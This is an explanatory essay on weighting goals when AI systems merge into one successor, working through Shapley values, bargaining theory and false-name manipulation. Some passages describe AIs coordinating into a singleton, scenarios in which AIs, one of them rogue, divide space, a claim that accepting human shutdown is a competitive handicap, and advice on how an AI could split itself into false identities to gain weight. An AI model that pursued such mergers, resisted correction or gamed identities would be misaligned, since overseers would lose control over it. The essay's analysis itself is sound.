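# Should contribution set the weights when AI objectives are merged? Shapley values, marginal products and desert

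## What does merging AI objectives involve, and why does it need weights?

In discussions of advanced AI, a merger is an agreement in which several AI systems with different goals hand their resources to one successor that pursues a combination of those goals. The idea comes from a small literature of mailing-list posts, forum essays and technical papers, and its mathematics comes mostly from welfare economics and bargaining theory. The successor needs weights, which are numbers that set how much each party's goals count, and there is no agreed way to choose them.

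An agent's objective can be written as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility (each outcome's number times its probability, added up). The numbers come from choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives the example of someone who likes bananas best and coconuts least. If a banana is set at 1 and a coconut at 0, and this person is indifferent between a strawberry and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry is worth 0.7. The endpoints are arbitrary, so setting the banana at 100 and the coconut at 20 would describe the same preferences. This is harmless for one person but becomes a problem when two people's numbers are added together.

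### The proposal

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, began with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, and then they pay for bargaining, for enforcing contracts and for the deals they miss because neither knows what the other knows. Or they can merge, which saves some of that but brings agency costs, since the people who run the combined firm have aims of their own. Dai's thought was that AIs could escape the agency costs. They would create a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their two utility functions,

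U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each party would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, Dai wrote, any society of AIs may end up merging voluntarily into a singleton, one agent that holds everything.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes one way the handover might go. An American and a Chinese AI design a "consensus" successor together, and the two countries then replace their old systems with it step by step under monitoring. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. So neither side needs to trust the other very much.

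The forum post *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, in which case "merge the utility functions" is no more of a plan for them than it is for humans. This seems a fair complaint about systems built from neural networks, whose goals nobody has written down. However, the parties might not need a written formula. If they could isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes, they could build a successor that optimises a weighted average of the two scores. Whether that part can be separated from the rest is an open question. The mathematics of merging assumes that utility functions exist.

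Dai later wrote in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it could apparently not merge with an AI that doesn't, or that does so on different terms. If merging is a large competitive advantage, that kind of safety feature puts an AI at a disadvantage.

### Paperclips and thumbtacks

The best-known example comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, which LessWrong quotes in its entry on "values handshakes", the forum's name for this kind of merger. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet they could fight, but war wastes resources, it could leave the winner too weak to face a third party, and the losing AI might do something terrible before it is defeated. They could also divide the universe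 between them. Alexander thinks they would do better to merge into one AI that holds both sets of values in proportion to each AI's strength. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win a war with 60% probability, they rewrite themselves as a successor that wants a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. The successor can use each resource for whatever it suits best, without trading, and it presents a united front to outsiders.

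The odds of victory and the destruction a war would cause set a range of acceptable deals, but something else has to pick the 60-40 split from within it. Suppose a war would destroy a tenth of everything, and each AI cares only about the expected amount of the universe it gets. Fighting is then worth 54% to the paperclip AI (0.6 × 0.9) and 36% to the thumbtack AI. Peace saves the remaining 10%, so any deal that gives the paperclip AI between 54% and 64% is better than war for both sides. Alexander also supposes that superintelligences might know in advance who would win. In that case the odds are 100-0, and the weaker AI's only bargaining power is what the stronger one would lose by fighting it.

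A 60-40 division of the universe is also a statement about shares, meaning what each party ends up with, and a share is a different thing from a weight. (A successor that put weight 0.6 on each paperclip and 0.4 on each thumbtack, with both equally cheap to make, would make only paperclips.)

### The frontier and the fallback

Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) gives an example that illustrates the general problem. Alice and Bob own a robot that will decide what happens to a cake. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. With Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, the robot's three options are the points (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). If the robot may also choose among them at random, with any probabilities, it can reach every point in the triangle they form. The two sides of the triangle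 that meet at the even split make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither party can gain without the other losing.

If Alice's utility has weight w and Bob's has weight 1 − w, all the outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on one downward-sloping line, and the larger w is, the steeper the line. Maximising the sum means sliding this line up and to the right, without changing its tilt, until it is about to leave the triangle. The robot chooses the outcome at the last point the line touches. For any w between 1/3 and 2/3, that point is the even split. Above 2/3 Alice gets the whole cake, and below 1/3 Bob does.

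The converse is also true: every point on the Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities. Coin tosses between outcomes fill in any dents in the set of available outcomes, so for any point on the frontier, there is a straight line that touches the set at that point and has all the rest on one side. The slope of this line gives a pair of weights. Critch proves a general version for two parties and any policy a machine might follow. This is why mergers need weights. If a proposed successor maximises no weighted sum, at least one party could do better without making the other worse off, and they should keep negotiating.

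The frontier includes many outcomes that the parties would never agree on. Critch points out, for example, that "maximise player 1's utility and ignore player 2" is Pareto optimal. The disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, rules out such deals. In the war between the AIs, it was 54 and 36. Each party has good reason to improve its own fallback. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), a paper about combining parts of a neural network, notes that a better fallback strengthens a player's bargaining position.

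The fallback can also leave the weights unable to determine a single outcome. Suppose Alice could get 22 without Bob's cooperation, so the even split is too little for her. She would accept a lottery with a one-fifth chance of the whole cake and a four-fifths chance of half, which is worth 22 to her and 16 to Bob. That lottery lies on the segment between (20, 20) and (30, 0), and every point on the segment maximises the weighted sum with w = 2/3. The weights therefore don't determine which of these outcomes the robot should bring about. Critch lists this as one of the gaps that a theory of negotiation would have to fill.

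### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave another argument for weighted sums in 1955. He assumed that a utility function can describe each group member's preferences, and that another can describe the group's ranking of options. He also assumed that whenever one option is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high, and ranks it higher if it is better for someone. It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members'. In a merger, the successor takes the place of the group, and the merging AIs are the members.

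Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's explanation needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a scale on which a banana is 1 and a coconut is 0. On Ann's scale an apple is worth a. On Bob's a strawberry is worth s. How good is it, for the two of them together, if Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry? Call the answer x, on a joint scale where bananas for both is 1 and coconuts for both is 0, and compare two coin tosses:

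- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry. Tails, both get coconuts.
- Heads, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut. Tails, Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Both tosses give Ann a half chance of an apple and Bob a half chance of a strawberry. Everyone is indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. The first toss is worth half of x. The second is worth half the value of "apple for Ann only" plus half the value of "strawberry for Bob only". Those two values are aw and sv, where w is the group's value for "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" and v is its value for the reverse. Hence x = aw + sv, a sum weighted by w and v.

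The proof shows that the weights exist, but not what they should be. The weight w is the value the group happens to place on giving Ann her favourite fruit and Bob his least favourite. It can be any number between 0 and 1, with v equal to 1 − w. The weights also mean little on their own. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* restates an old criticism by Amartya Sen, John Broome and John Weymark that nothing in the theorem separates a person's weight from the scale of that person's utility. In the cake example, multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten, so that half a cake is worth 200 to her and a whole one 300, doesn't change her preferences. But equal weights, which used to split the cake evenly, now give her all of it. "Equal weights" or "weights of 60 and 40" therefore mean nothing until someone also specifies how to put the parties' utilities on a common scale.

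All this assumes that the parties agree about the facts. Critch's main result is that when they disagree, a successor on the Pareto frontier must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, not an average of their beliefs as Dai had suggested. The successor must also shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the successor observes. If Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint and Bob is 90% sure of a green one, both would rather give the whole cake to whoever is right, for an expected utility of 27 each, than take a certain 20.

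### Who says what about the weights

Recent writing on AI mergers contains little about where the weights would come from. *AI 2027* describes a real compromise between the two AIs' values but gives no rule for the proportions. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs divide up space. A Chinese system gets 50%, a rogue American one gets 25%, and a third AI that acts for the United States and its allies gets 25%. The first two would probably lose an all-out war, but they get three quarters between them because the third AI hates the destruction a war would bring and prefers a small, certain share to the risk of losing everything. The terms therefore depend largely on the threat of harm and the third AI's dislike of risk, rather than on raw strength. The scenario has no merged utility function, and the percentages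 are shares of territory, which a jointly built AI then enforces.

*Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a paper on binding agreements, comes closer to a recommendation. It argues that a designer can choose the rule by which software agents divide the gains, and that the choice matters a great deal because, under a far-sighted version of the rule, merging benefits every party in the long run as well as in its immediate payoff. The paper also warns that a coalition of all the negotiating parties can be efficient for its members but a cartel to outsiders, a risk that applies to any merger.

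*Acausal Now*, a forum post, describes humans and aliens who invest in each other's companies and so come to share a blend of values. The weight on each side's values depends on the resources that its companies can be expected to gather, which makes it closer to a founder's stake in a business than to a threat or a chance of winning a war.

Power and contribution are the two candidate grounds for the weights, and they can favour different sides. Suppose the paperclip AI would win 60% of wars because it has better missiles, while the thumbtack AI owns nine tenths of the factories that the successor will run. Weighting by power would favour paperclips, while weighting by contribution would strongly favour thumbtacks. Factories or compute are only the crudest measure of contribution. An economist might prefer a party's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of what it supplies.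 A game theorist might prefer the Shapley value, which averages what a party adds over every order in which the parties could join.

No published text appears to propose Shapley weights for AI mergers explicitly, so the case for them has to come from cooperative game theory, the economics of conflict and the philosophy of desert. One difficulty is that the Shapley value divides up a gain, and it isn't clear how to turn a share of that gain into a number that multiplies a utility function. Another is that the ability to wreck a deal might itself count as a contribution, in which case weighting by contribution would amount to weighting by power. Even if contribution and power can be separated, defenders of Shapley weights still have to explain why supplying more of the chips should entitle an agent to more say over the future, and what happens to those who supplied none.

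## How does the Shapley value measure what each party contributes?

How much a party contributes to a merger depends on what the other parties bring as well as on what it brings itself. A chip designer adds a great deal to a group that owns a chip factory and nothing to a group without one. To measure contribution, one has to know what every possible group of the parties could achieve without the others. Game theorists call any such group a coalition. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total it can secure by itself, and the empty coalition has a worth of 0. Party i's marginal contribution to S is the change in worth when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

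The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages these marginal contributions. Imagine that the parties walk into a room one at a time, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the worth of the group already inside. The payments depend on who comes first, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. For n parties the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

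where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't include i, |S| is the number of parties in S, and n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the parties ahead of i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind, and n! orders altogether.

The Shapley value requires a total that the parties can divide. This usually means assuming transferable utility, where all parties value one freely exchangeable good, such as money, at the same constant rate. Seven paperclips and four thumbtacks don't add up to an amount of anything that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI both want, so it is easiest to treat worth as a quantity of a resource every party can use, such as energy. The standard model also assumes that outsiders can't change what a coalition secures, so it leaves out threats.

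Engineers already use the Shapley value to share credit among AI systems. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes a way to train teams of language-model agents in which each agent's reward depends on its Shapley value, and a negative value means the agent made the team worse. The method credits agents for their work on a task but doesn't give them influence over the team's goals.

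### A merger of three parties

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, are considering a merger. Alone, A could secure 4 units of energy a year, B could secure 2 and C nothing. A and B together would secure 10. C owns a fuel that only A's power plants can burn, so A and C would secure 6, while B and C would secure only the 2 that B has anyway. All three would secure 12. They can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
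|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **4** | **1** |

In the order B, A, C, for example, B enters an empty room and adds 2. A then brings the total to 10, so it adds 8, and C adds the last 2. Every row adds up to 12 because each party receives the difference between one running total and the next, so the averages also add up to 12.

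A quicker way to get the same numbers is to split the gains from cooperation. A can secure 4 alone and B can secure 2. A and B create an extra 4 by working together, and A and C create an extra 2. Each pair splits its gain equally, so A gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, B gets 2 + 2 = 4, and C gets 1. This method works for any set of worths. Define the synergy of a group as whatever it creates beyond the worths of its individual members and the synergies of the smaller groups inside it. A synergy can be negative. The Shapley value gives each party its own worth plus an equal share of the synergy of every group it belongs to.

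### Paying everyone as if they came last

If each party instead received the amount by which the total would fall without it, the shares would add up to more than the total. Without A, the total would fall from 12 to 2, so A would get 10. By the same reasoning, B would get 6 and C would get 2. These shares add up to 18, which is 6 too many because each shared gain is counted twice. The 4 that A and B create together disappears if either of them leaves, so both get full credit for it. The same is true of the 2 that A and C create.

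The payments can also add up to too little. *Shapley values*, an essay arguing for Shapley values over this kind of counterfactual credit, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either had not invented it, the world would still have calculus, so each would receive nothing. The Shapley value gives them half each. Scaling all the payments down can correct an overpayment, and in the energy merger it even gives sensible-looking numbers (6⅔, 4 and 1⅓), but no scaling can correct the calculus case, because both payments are zero.

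Last-joiner credit also gives bad incentives. In another of the essay's examples, twenty people can each do a project worth 10 alone, for a total of 200, or all join one project worth 100 that fails if anyone drops out. Each person's departure would cost the joint project 100, so people who want the most last-joiner credit will choose it, even though it produces half as much value. Each person's Shapley value is 5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one. Similarly, an AI that expected weight in proportion to what a merger would lose without it would have a reason to prefer mergers that depended heavily on it.

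Economists have long wanted to pay people by their marginal contributions, and Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a way to do this with payments that add up to the total available, which Hart had developed with Andreu Mas-Colell. The method gives every coalition a number called its potential, with 0 for the empty coalition. It sets the potentials so that, if we work out how far a coalition's potential would fall if each member alone left, the falls add up to the coalition's worth. The potential of one party alone is therefore its worth, which is 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. For A and B, the potential P must satisfy (P − 2) + (P − 4) = 10, so P = 8. The same calculation gives 5 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. For all three, (P − 2) + (P − 5) + (P − 8) = 12, so P = 9. The potential falls from 9 to 2 without A, to 5 without B and to 8 without C. These falls of 7, 4 and 1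 are again the Shapley values.

Even if the shares add up to the total, some parties might do better by leaving, alone or together. In the energy merger none can. A gets 7 against the 4 it could secure alone, B gets 4 against 2, and C gets 1 against 0. A and B together get 11 against 10, A and C get 8 against 6, and B and C get 5 against 2. This puts the division in what game theorists call the core. The energy merger is a convex game, meaning that no party ever adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cooperative Games* show that convex games always have a non-empty core, and the Shapley value of a convex game always lies in it. Neither is guaranteed for games that aren't convex.

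### Why this average and not another

Shapley derived the formula from a short list of requirements. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the original version, which had three axioms. Later authors usually state four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the worth of all the parties together.
- Symmetry: two parties that add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.
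- Null party: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two sets of gains have nothing to do with each other, a party's payment from both together is the sum of its payments from each.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. To see why, take a game that produces a value of 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Parties outside the group add nothing, so they get nothing. Parties inside it are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts, and by efficiency those amounts add up to 1. Any other game is a sum of such games, scaled up or down, so by additivity each party gets the sum of its amounts from those games.

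Efficiency and symmetry are easy to accept. Critics of the null-party axiom object that it gives nothing to those who can't help. Additivity is harder to justify as fair, and it seems more like a mathematical convenience than a principle people appeal to when they feel cheated by a deal.

The economist H. Peyton Young showed that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity (Young 1982; the result appeared in a journal in 1985). *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* replaces additivity and the null-party axiom with the requirement that a party's payment must not fall if its marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Young pointed out that the proof uses an even weaker condition, that a party's payment depends only on its own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this condition singles out the Shapley value.

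This determines C's payment in the energy merger. C adds 2 to any coalition that includes A and nothing to any other. In a poorer merger, where the only gain is the 2 that A and C create together, C's marginal contributions are the same, so its payment must be the same. B adds nothing to any coalition in the poorer merger, so it must get what it would get if there were nothing to gain, when symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. A and C are interchangeable there, so they split the 2 equally and get 1 each. C must therefore get 1 in the energy merger too.

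B's payoff follows in the same way. Imagine a merger without C's fuel, where B has 2 of its own and A and B create 4 more together. B's marginal contributions are the same as in the energy merger, so B gets the same payoff in both. C adds nothing and gets nothing. A's marginal contributions would be the same if B didn't have its own 2, and A and B would then be interchangeable and split the 4 equally. So A gets 2 and B gets the remaining 4 of the 6. In the energy merger, then, B gets 4, C gets 1, and A gets the remaining 7.

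Young's theorem is probably the best theoretical argument that a contribution-based rule should use the Shapley value. It shows that no other rule divides everything, treats equal contributors equally and depends only on what each party adds. But the result depends heavily on the second condition, symmetry, which makes every order of arrival equally likely. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, argue that this is often wrong for machine-learning data, where one contributor's data may be a copy or a modified version of another's. Their alternative leaves out orders in which the copy arrives before the original, and lets the designer assign weights that make some contributors more likely to arrive late. Merging an AI with a second AI fine-tuned from it would raise the same question. But a designer who used weighted orders to find the parties' weights would first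 need a set of weights from another source.

### Two parties

With only two parties there are two orders, and the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)] = v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)].

When two parties merge, the Shapley value gives each what it could secure alone plus half of the surplus. If A and B merged without C, the surplus would be 10 − 4 − 2 = 4, so A would get 6 and B would get 4.

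In a two-party merger, the Shapley value gives one party more than the other only if it could produce more on its own. Suppose the thumbtack AI owns nine tenths of the factories, and the paperclip AI owns the other tenth and the only software that can run any of them. Neither can make anything alone, so each gets half of the total. If the thumbtack AI builds more factories and the total rises from 12 to 20, each party's share rises from 6 to 10. This may surprise people who expect "weight by contribution" to give each side back what it put in.

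With two parties, the Shapley value is also hard to distinguish from the result of ordinary bargaining. If talks fail, each party falls back on what it can secure alone, and two bargainers in equal positions would split the surplus evenly. Distinguishing contribution from bargaining position requires at least three parties, or some reason to think that a party's fallback differs from its stand-alone worth.

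### Who counts as one party?

The calculations so far take the list of parties as given, but someone has to decide what counts as one party, and that choice changes the answer even when nobody is cheating. *Shapley values* gives a hypothetical example in which a state in India vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as the ten agencies whose work the campaign can't do without, the charity's value drops to about 45,000.

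For software, there may be no natural way to decide what counts as one party. A company might run a million instances of one model, which could count as one party, a million parties, or one party per team of instances. An AI that stood to gain from one answer could also organize itself to make that answer look right.

In 2005 Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues showed in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* how an agent can gain from this kind of manipulation. They describe each agent by its skills, which include resources. Suppose a project needs three skills and is worth 1 with all three and nothing otherwise. Agent 1 has one of the skills and agent 2 has the other two. Both agents are essential, so each gets 1/2. But if agent 2 signs up under two names, with one skill each, there seem to be three essential agents. Each name gets 1/3, so agent 2 gets 2/3 for the same work.

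A party gains still more by using more names. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that when n parties are all essential and one of them splits into k essential parts, its payment grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). With a single partner, a party using k names gets k/(k + 1) of the total, so a party using ten names gets 10/11. They add that if each name has a fixed cost, adding another eventually becomes unprofitable. If each extra name costs 1% of the total, a party with one honest partner does best with nine names, receiving 90% of the total and paying 8% for the extra names.

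The partner can do the same. With k names on one side and m on the other, the first side gets k/(k + m). If each extra name costs 1% of the total, neither side has a reason to change its number once both have 25. Each side then gets half, as it would if both had one name, but together they have spent 48% of the total on names.

Splitting can also backfire. Suppose a pair of gloves is worth 1 and a single glove is worth nothing. One agent has a left glove and another has two right gloves. Neither can make a pair alone, so each gets 1/2. If the owner of the right gloves splits into two agents with one glove each, the left glove's owner needs only one of them. The left glove adds 1 unless it arrives first, so its value is 2/3. The right gloves get 1/6 each, and their real owner has gone from 1/2 to 1/3. Yokoo and colleagues also point out the reverse: two separate owners of right gloves can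 raise their joint payment from 1/3 to 1/2 by pretending to be one agent. (The glove game also shows that a Shapley division can be unstable. The left glove's owner and one of the right gloves' owners get 5/6 between them, and they could have the whole 1 if they left the third out.)

Whether splitting helps a party depends on the synergies. If B faces one other party, A, and splits in two, any synergy between A and just one half of B is still split equally. A synergy that needs A and both halves used to be split between two parties and is now split among three, so B's share of it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. B's total therefore changes by one sixth of the three-way synergy. In the project with three essential skills, that synergy is 1, so B gains 1/6. In the glove game, each of the two possible pairs has a synergy of 1 but only one pair can form, so the three-way synergy is −1 and B loses 1/6.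 The energy merger has no three-way synergy, so B and C together get 5 whether they count as one party or two.

An AI that can divide itself should therefore split its resources into pieces that need each other, for example by registering its chips under one name and the software that runs them under another. Copying itself is riskier. If an AI is one of two essential parties and makes a copy that can do everything it does, it is in the same position as the owner of the right gloves, and its total payment drops from 1/2 to 1/3. With nine interchangeable instances, the total would drop to 1/10. But copying raises an AI's total payment when a rival supplies the same thing. If Newton had registered as two mathematicians, they would have got 2/3 of the credit for calculus, and Leibniz would have got 1/3.

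The closest thing to real evidence comes from research on proposals to pay suppliers of machine-learning data according to their Shapley values. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call splitting up data to collect a larger payment a "shell company attack". They prove that splitting a batch raises its expected payment whenever the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly at first and more slowly later, a common pattern in learning curves. In experiments by Burnat and Davidson with synthetic data, suppliers who submitted duplicates and near-duplicates under extra identities raised their Shapley payments by a factor of 1.74.

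Extra identities are already common among AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million of them, and that security researchers could establish only around 17,000 human principals behind them, or about 88 agents per person. This suggests that a merger couldn't treat each registered name as a separate party. It isn't evidence that anyone was gaming a division of gains, since a person can have good reasons to run many agents.

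### Can a better rule stop the splitting?

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no rule that divides everything and treats interchangeable parties equally can be safe against false names. In the project with three essential skills, any such rule has to give 1/2 each to two agents and 1/3 each to three, so an agent with two of the skills can always raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by posing as two agents. Yokoo and colleagues also prove that it is computationally hard in general to find out whether false names would help, but this offers little protection because the answer is obvious in small cases like these.

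One response is to use the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every coalition the same weight in the average and whose payments needn't add up to the total. With two essential parties, each gets 1/2. With three, each gets 1/4, so a party that splits in two gains nothing, and Burnat and Davidson show that splitting further makes it worse off. The three payments add up to only 3/4, which might be tolerable for a data market, since it can leave some money unspent. But a merged objective depends only on the ratios between its weights, so three equal payments give three equal weights, and the party with two names would again have 2/3.

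Another response is to give each skill its own Shapley value and each agent the sum for the skills it brings. Yokoo and colleagues show that a skill's value then doesn't depend on who brings it, so agents gain nothing from false names or collusion. Lee, Tang and colleagues reach a similar answer for data. Their axioms allow only one rule, which adds up the values of the individual data points in a batch. This stops the manipulation, but partly by giving agents what they would have gained from it. In the project with three essential skills, agent 2 now gets 2/3 without lying. The dispute shifts to how skills are listed, because whoever decides that "running a data center" is one skill and "designing chips" is five has already decided most of the outcome.

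Valuing skills also makes it profitable to hide some. The owner of two right gloves gets 1/6 for each, or 1/3 in total. If it admits to only one, both remaining gloves appear essential and it gets 1/2. Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, remove this incentive. They calculate Shapley values once, as if every possible skill were present, and then divide what the actual skills produce in proportion to those values. The left glove has a value of 2/3 and each right glove 1/6, a ratio of four to one, so an owner who hides a right glove now gets 1/5 instead of 1/3. In randomly generated games with 3 to 12 skills, the payments under this method differed from the ordinary Shapley values by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

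The drawback is that payments now depend on skills that perhaps nobody has. If only one left glove and one right glove exist, both are essential, yet the left one gets 4/5 because a second right glove could have existed. Ohta and colleagues prove that no rule can keep the null-party axiom, divide everything and be safe from hiding and splitting. Their own rule uses weaker versions of the null-party axiom, symmetry and additivity, so a merger that adopted it would give up the full axioms that made the Shapley value attractive.

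The remaining option is to work out which names belong to the same party. Burnat and Davidson group contributions that look like copies of one another and calculate a value for each group. In their experiments, this cut the gain from duplicates from a factor of 1.74 to 0.96, so cheating slightly lost money. But this doesn't work when a supplier divides its data into parts with no overlap, because nothing in the data links the names. The buyer then needs outside evidence, such as linked accounts or identity checks. An AI that had put its chips under one name and its software under another would be hard to detect for the same reason.

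Merging AIs may have evidence of false names that data markets lack. An agent gains from a false name in a merger only if the name's weight goes to the agent's own goals. So if the parties can inspect each other's utility functions, which they would probably need to do anyway to build the successor, they could treat everyone with the same utility function as one party. Agents might try to get around this by giving their false names slightly different goals, and the rule would then need some measure of how different goals must be to count as separate. The rule would also lump together independent AIs that happen to want the same thing. If two such AIs each had an essential skill and merged with a third that had another, the two would get 1/2 between them instead of 2/3.

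## How does a share of the gains become a weight in a merged objective?

Once the parties to a merger have agreed who counts as one party and worked out their Shapley values (7, 4 and 1 units a year in the energy merger), they know how much energy each should end up with. But the weights that would produce this division depend on how much each party values additional energy.

Suppose a successor divides one unit of a resource between two AIs, whose utilities have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and depend on their shares in the same way. The successor gives each bit of the resource to whichever AI's gain adds more to the weighted sum. If utility is the logarithm of the share, an extra bit is worth 1/x per unit to an AI that already has x. The weighted gains are equal when 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), which gives a 60-40 split. If utility is the square root of the share, the ratio of the shares is the square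 of the ratio of the weights, or 2.25 to 1, and the split is about 69-31. If utility is the share itself, the first AI gets everything, just as a successor with these weights would make only paperclips.

The same thing happens in the energy merger if the parties use their Shapley values as weights:

| Utility of an amount x of energy | What A, B and C get under weights of 7, 4 and 1 | Weights that produce 7, 4 and 1 |
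|---|---|---|
| ln x | 7, 4, 1 | 58%, 33%, 8% |
| √x | 8.9, 2.9, 0.2 | 47%, 35%, 18% |
| x | 12, 0, 0 | no weights single it out |

B would refuse the deal in the last row because it could get 2 units alone. The parties can use their Shapley values directly as weights in the merged objective only in the logarithmic case.

### When the frontier is a straight line

The last row is awkward because it is the case where the Shapley value is easiest to calculate. If all parties value energy at the same constant rate, moving a unit from one to another never changes the total, so the Pareto frontier is flat. With unequal weights, the successor gives everything to the party with the largest weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent among all divisions of the 12 units, including 7, 4 and 1, but also 0, 0 and 12.

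One suggestion from forum discussions of AI merging is to bargain over a lottery. The parties agree on a probability distribution over sets of weights, draw one set, and build the successor with it. In the energy merger, A's goals would get all the weight with probability 7/12, B's with probability 4/12 and C's with probability 1/12. The expected amounts are 7, 4 and 1, and parties with linear utility care only about expected amounts. Contribution would then set the probabilities in the draw instead of the weights. The same method fills the gap in the cake example. Giving Alice a weight just above 2/3 with probability 1/5, and just below 2/3 otherwise, produces the lottery that she would accept.

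The drawback of the lottery is that one party wins everything and the other two will wish they had never signed, so it only works if nobody can back out after the draw. It is also wasteful for parties who gain less from each additional unit of the resource. With square-root utility, a 60% chance of the whole resource gives an expected utility of 0.6, while a certain 60% of it gives 0.77. Such parties should agree on a single set of weights instead of a lottery.

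The parties could instead keep equal weights and write the division into the agreement as a separate rule. *Bargaining with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2025) gives a similar example, in which two towns plan to build a park that costs 10. At one site the park is worth 10 to the first town and 5 to the second, and at the other it is worth 5 and 8. The towns choose the first site because its total value, 15, is larger. Each town then makes a claim equal to the park's value at the site it likes best, which is 10 for the first and 8 for the second. If those claims count in full, each town gets half of the 15, adjusted by how far its claim lies above or below the average of 9, so the first gets 8.5 and the second 6.5. After they split the cost equally, they are left with 3.5 and 1.5. Because a unit of money counts the same for both towns, they choose the site using equal weights, and their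 claims then determine how they divide the gains.

### Shapley's procedure

Paperclip and thumbtack AIs may have no common currency at all. Lloyd Shapley had an answer for this case too. The idea in Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, which appeared in a conference volume in 1969, is to look for scaling factors on the parties' utilities that make one outcome both efficient and equitable. Game theorists call these factors comparison weights. The search goes as follows:

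1. Choose a positive comparison weight λᵢ for each party.
2. For each coalition S, find the largest weighted total λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … that its members can achieve by themselves. Treat this as the coalition's worth.
3. Calculate the Shapley value of the resulting game, as if the parties could pass weighted utility around like money.
4. Divide each party's payment by its weight, which turns it back into that party's own utility.
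5. Check whether the parties can actually achieve these utilities together. If they can, accept the result. If they can't, start again with other weights.

An example in Aumann's *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value* (1983) shows how the search works. Two parties each get nothing alone, but together they can reach any pair of payoffs (x₁, x₂) for which x₁ + x₂ is at most 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 8. The frontier runs from (0, 4) to a corner at (4, 2) and then to (6, 0). Because neither party gets anything alone, the Shapley value splits the weighted total equally between them.

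| Weights | Largest weighted total | Payoffs after dividing the weights out | Can the parties achieve them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 6 | (3, 3) | No, because 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 7 | (3.5, 2.33) | No, because 3.5 + 2 × 2.33 = 8.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | (4, 2) | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 12 | (6, 2) | No, because 6 + 2 = 8 |

No other weights work, so the value is (4, 2), and the party with the smaller payoff has the larger weight. The example also shows why Shapley required the same weights to make an outcome both equitable and efficient. If the parties insisted on equal payoffs, they could get at most 2⅔ each. That outcome is equitable under equal weights, but it isn't efficient under them because (4, 2) has a higher total. It is efficient only under weights of 1 and 2.

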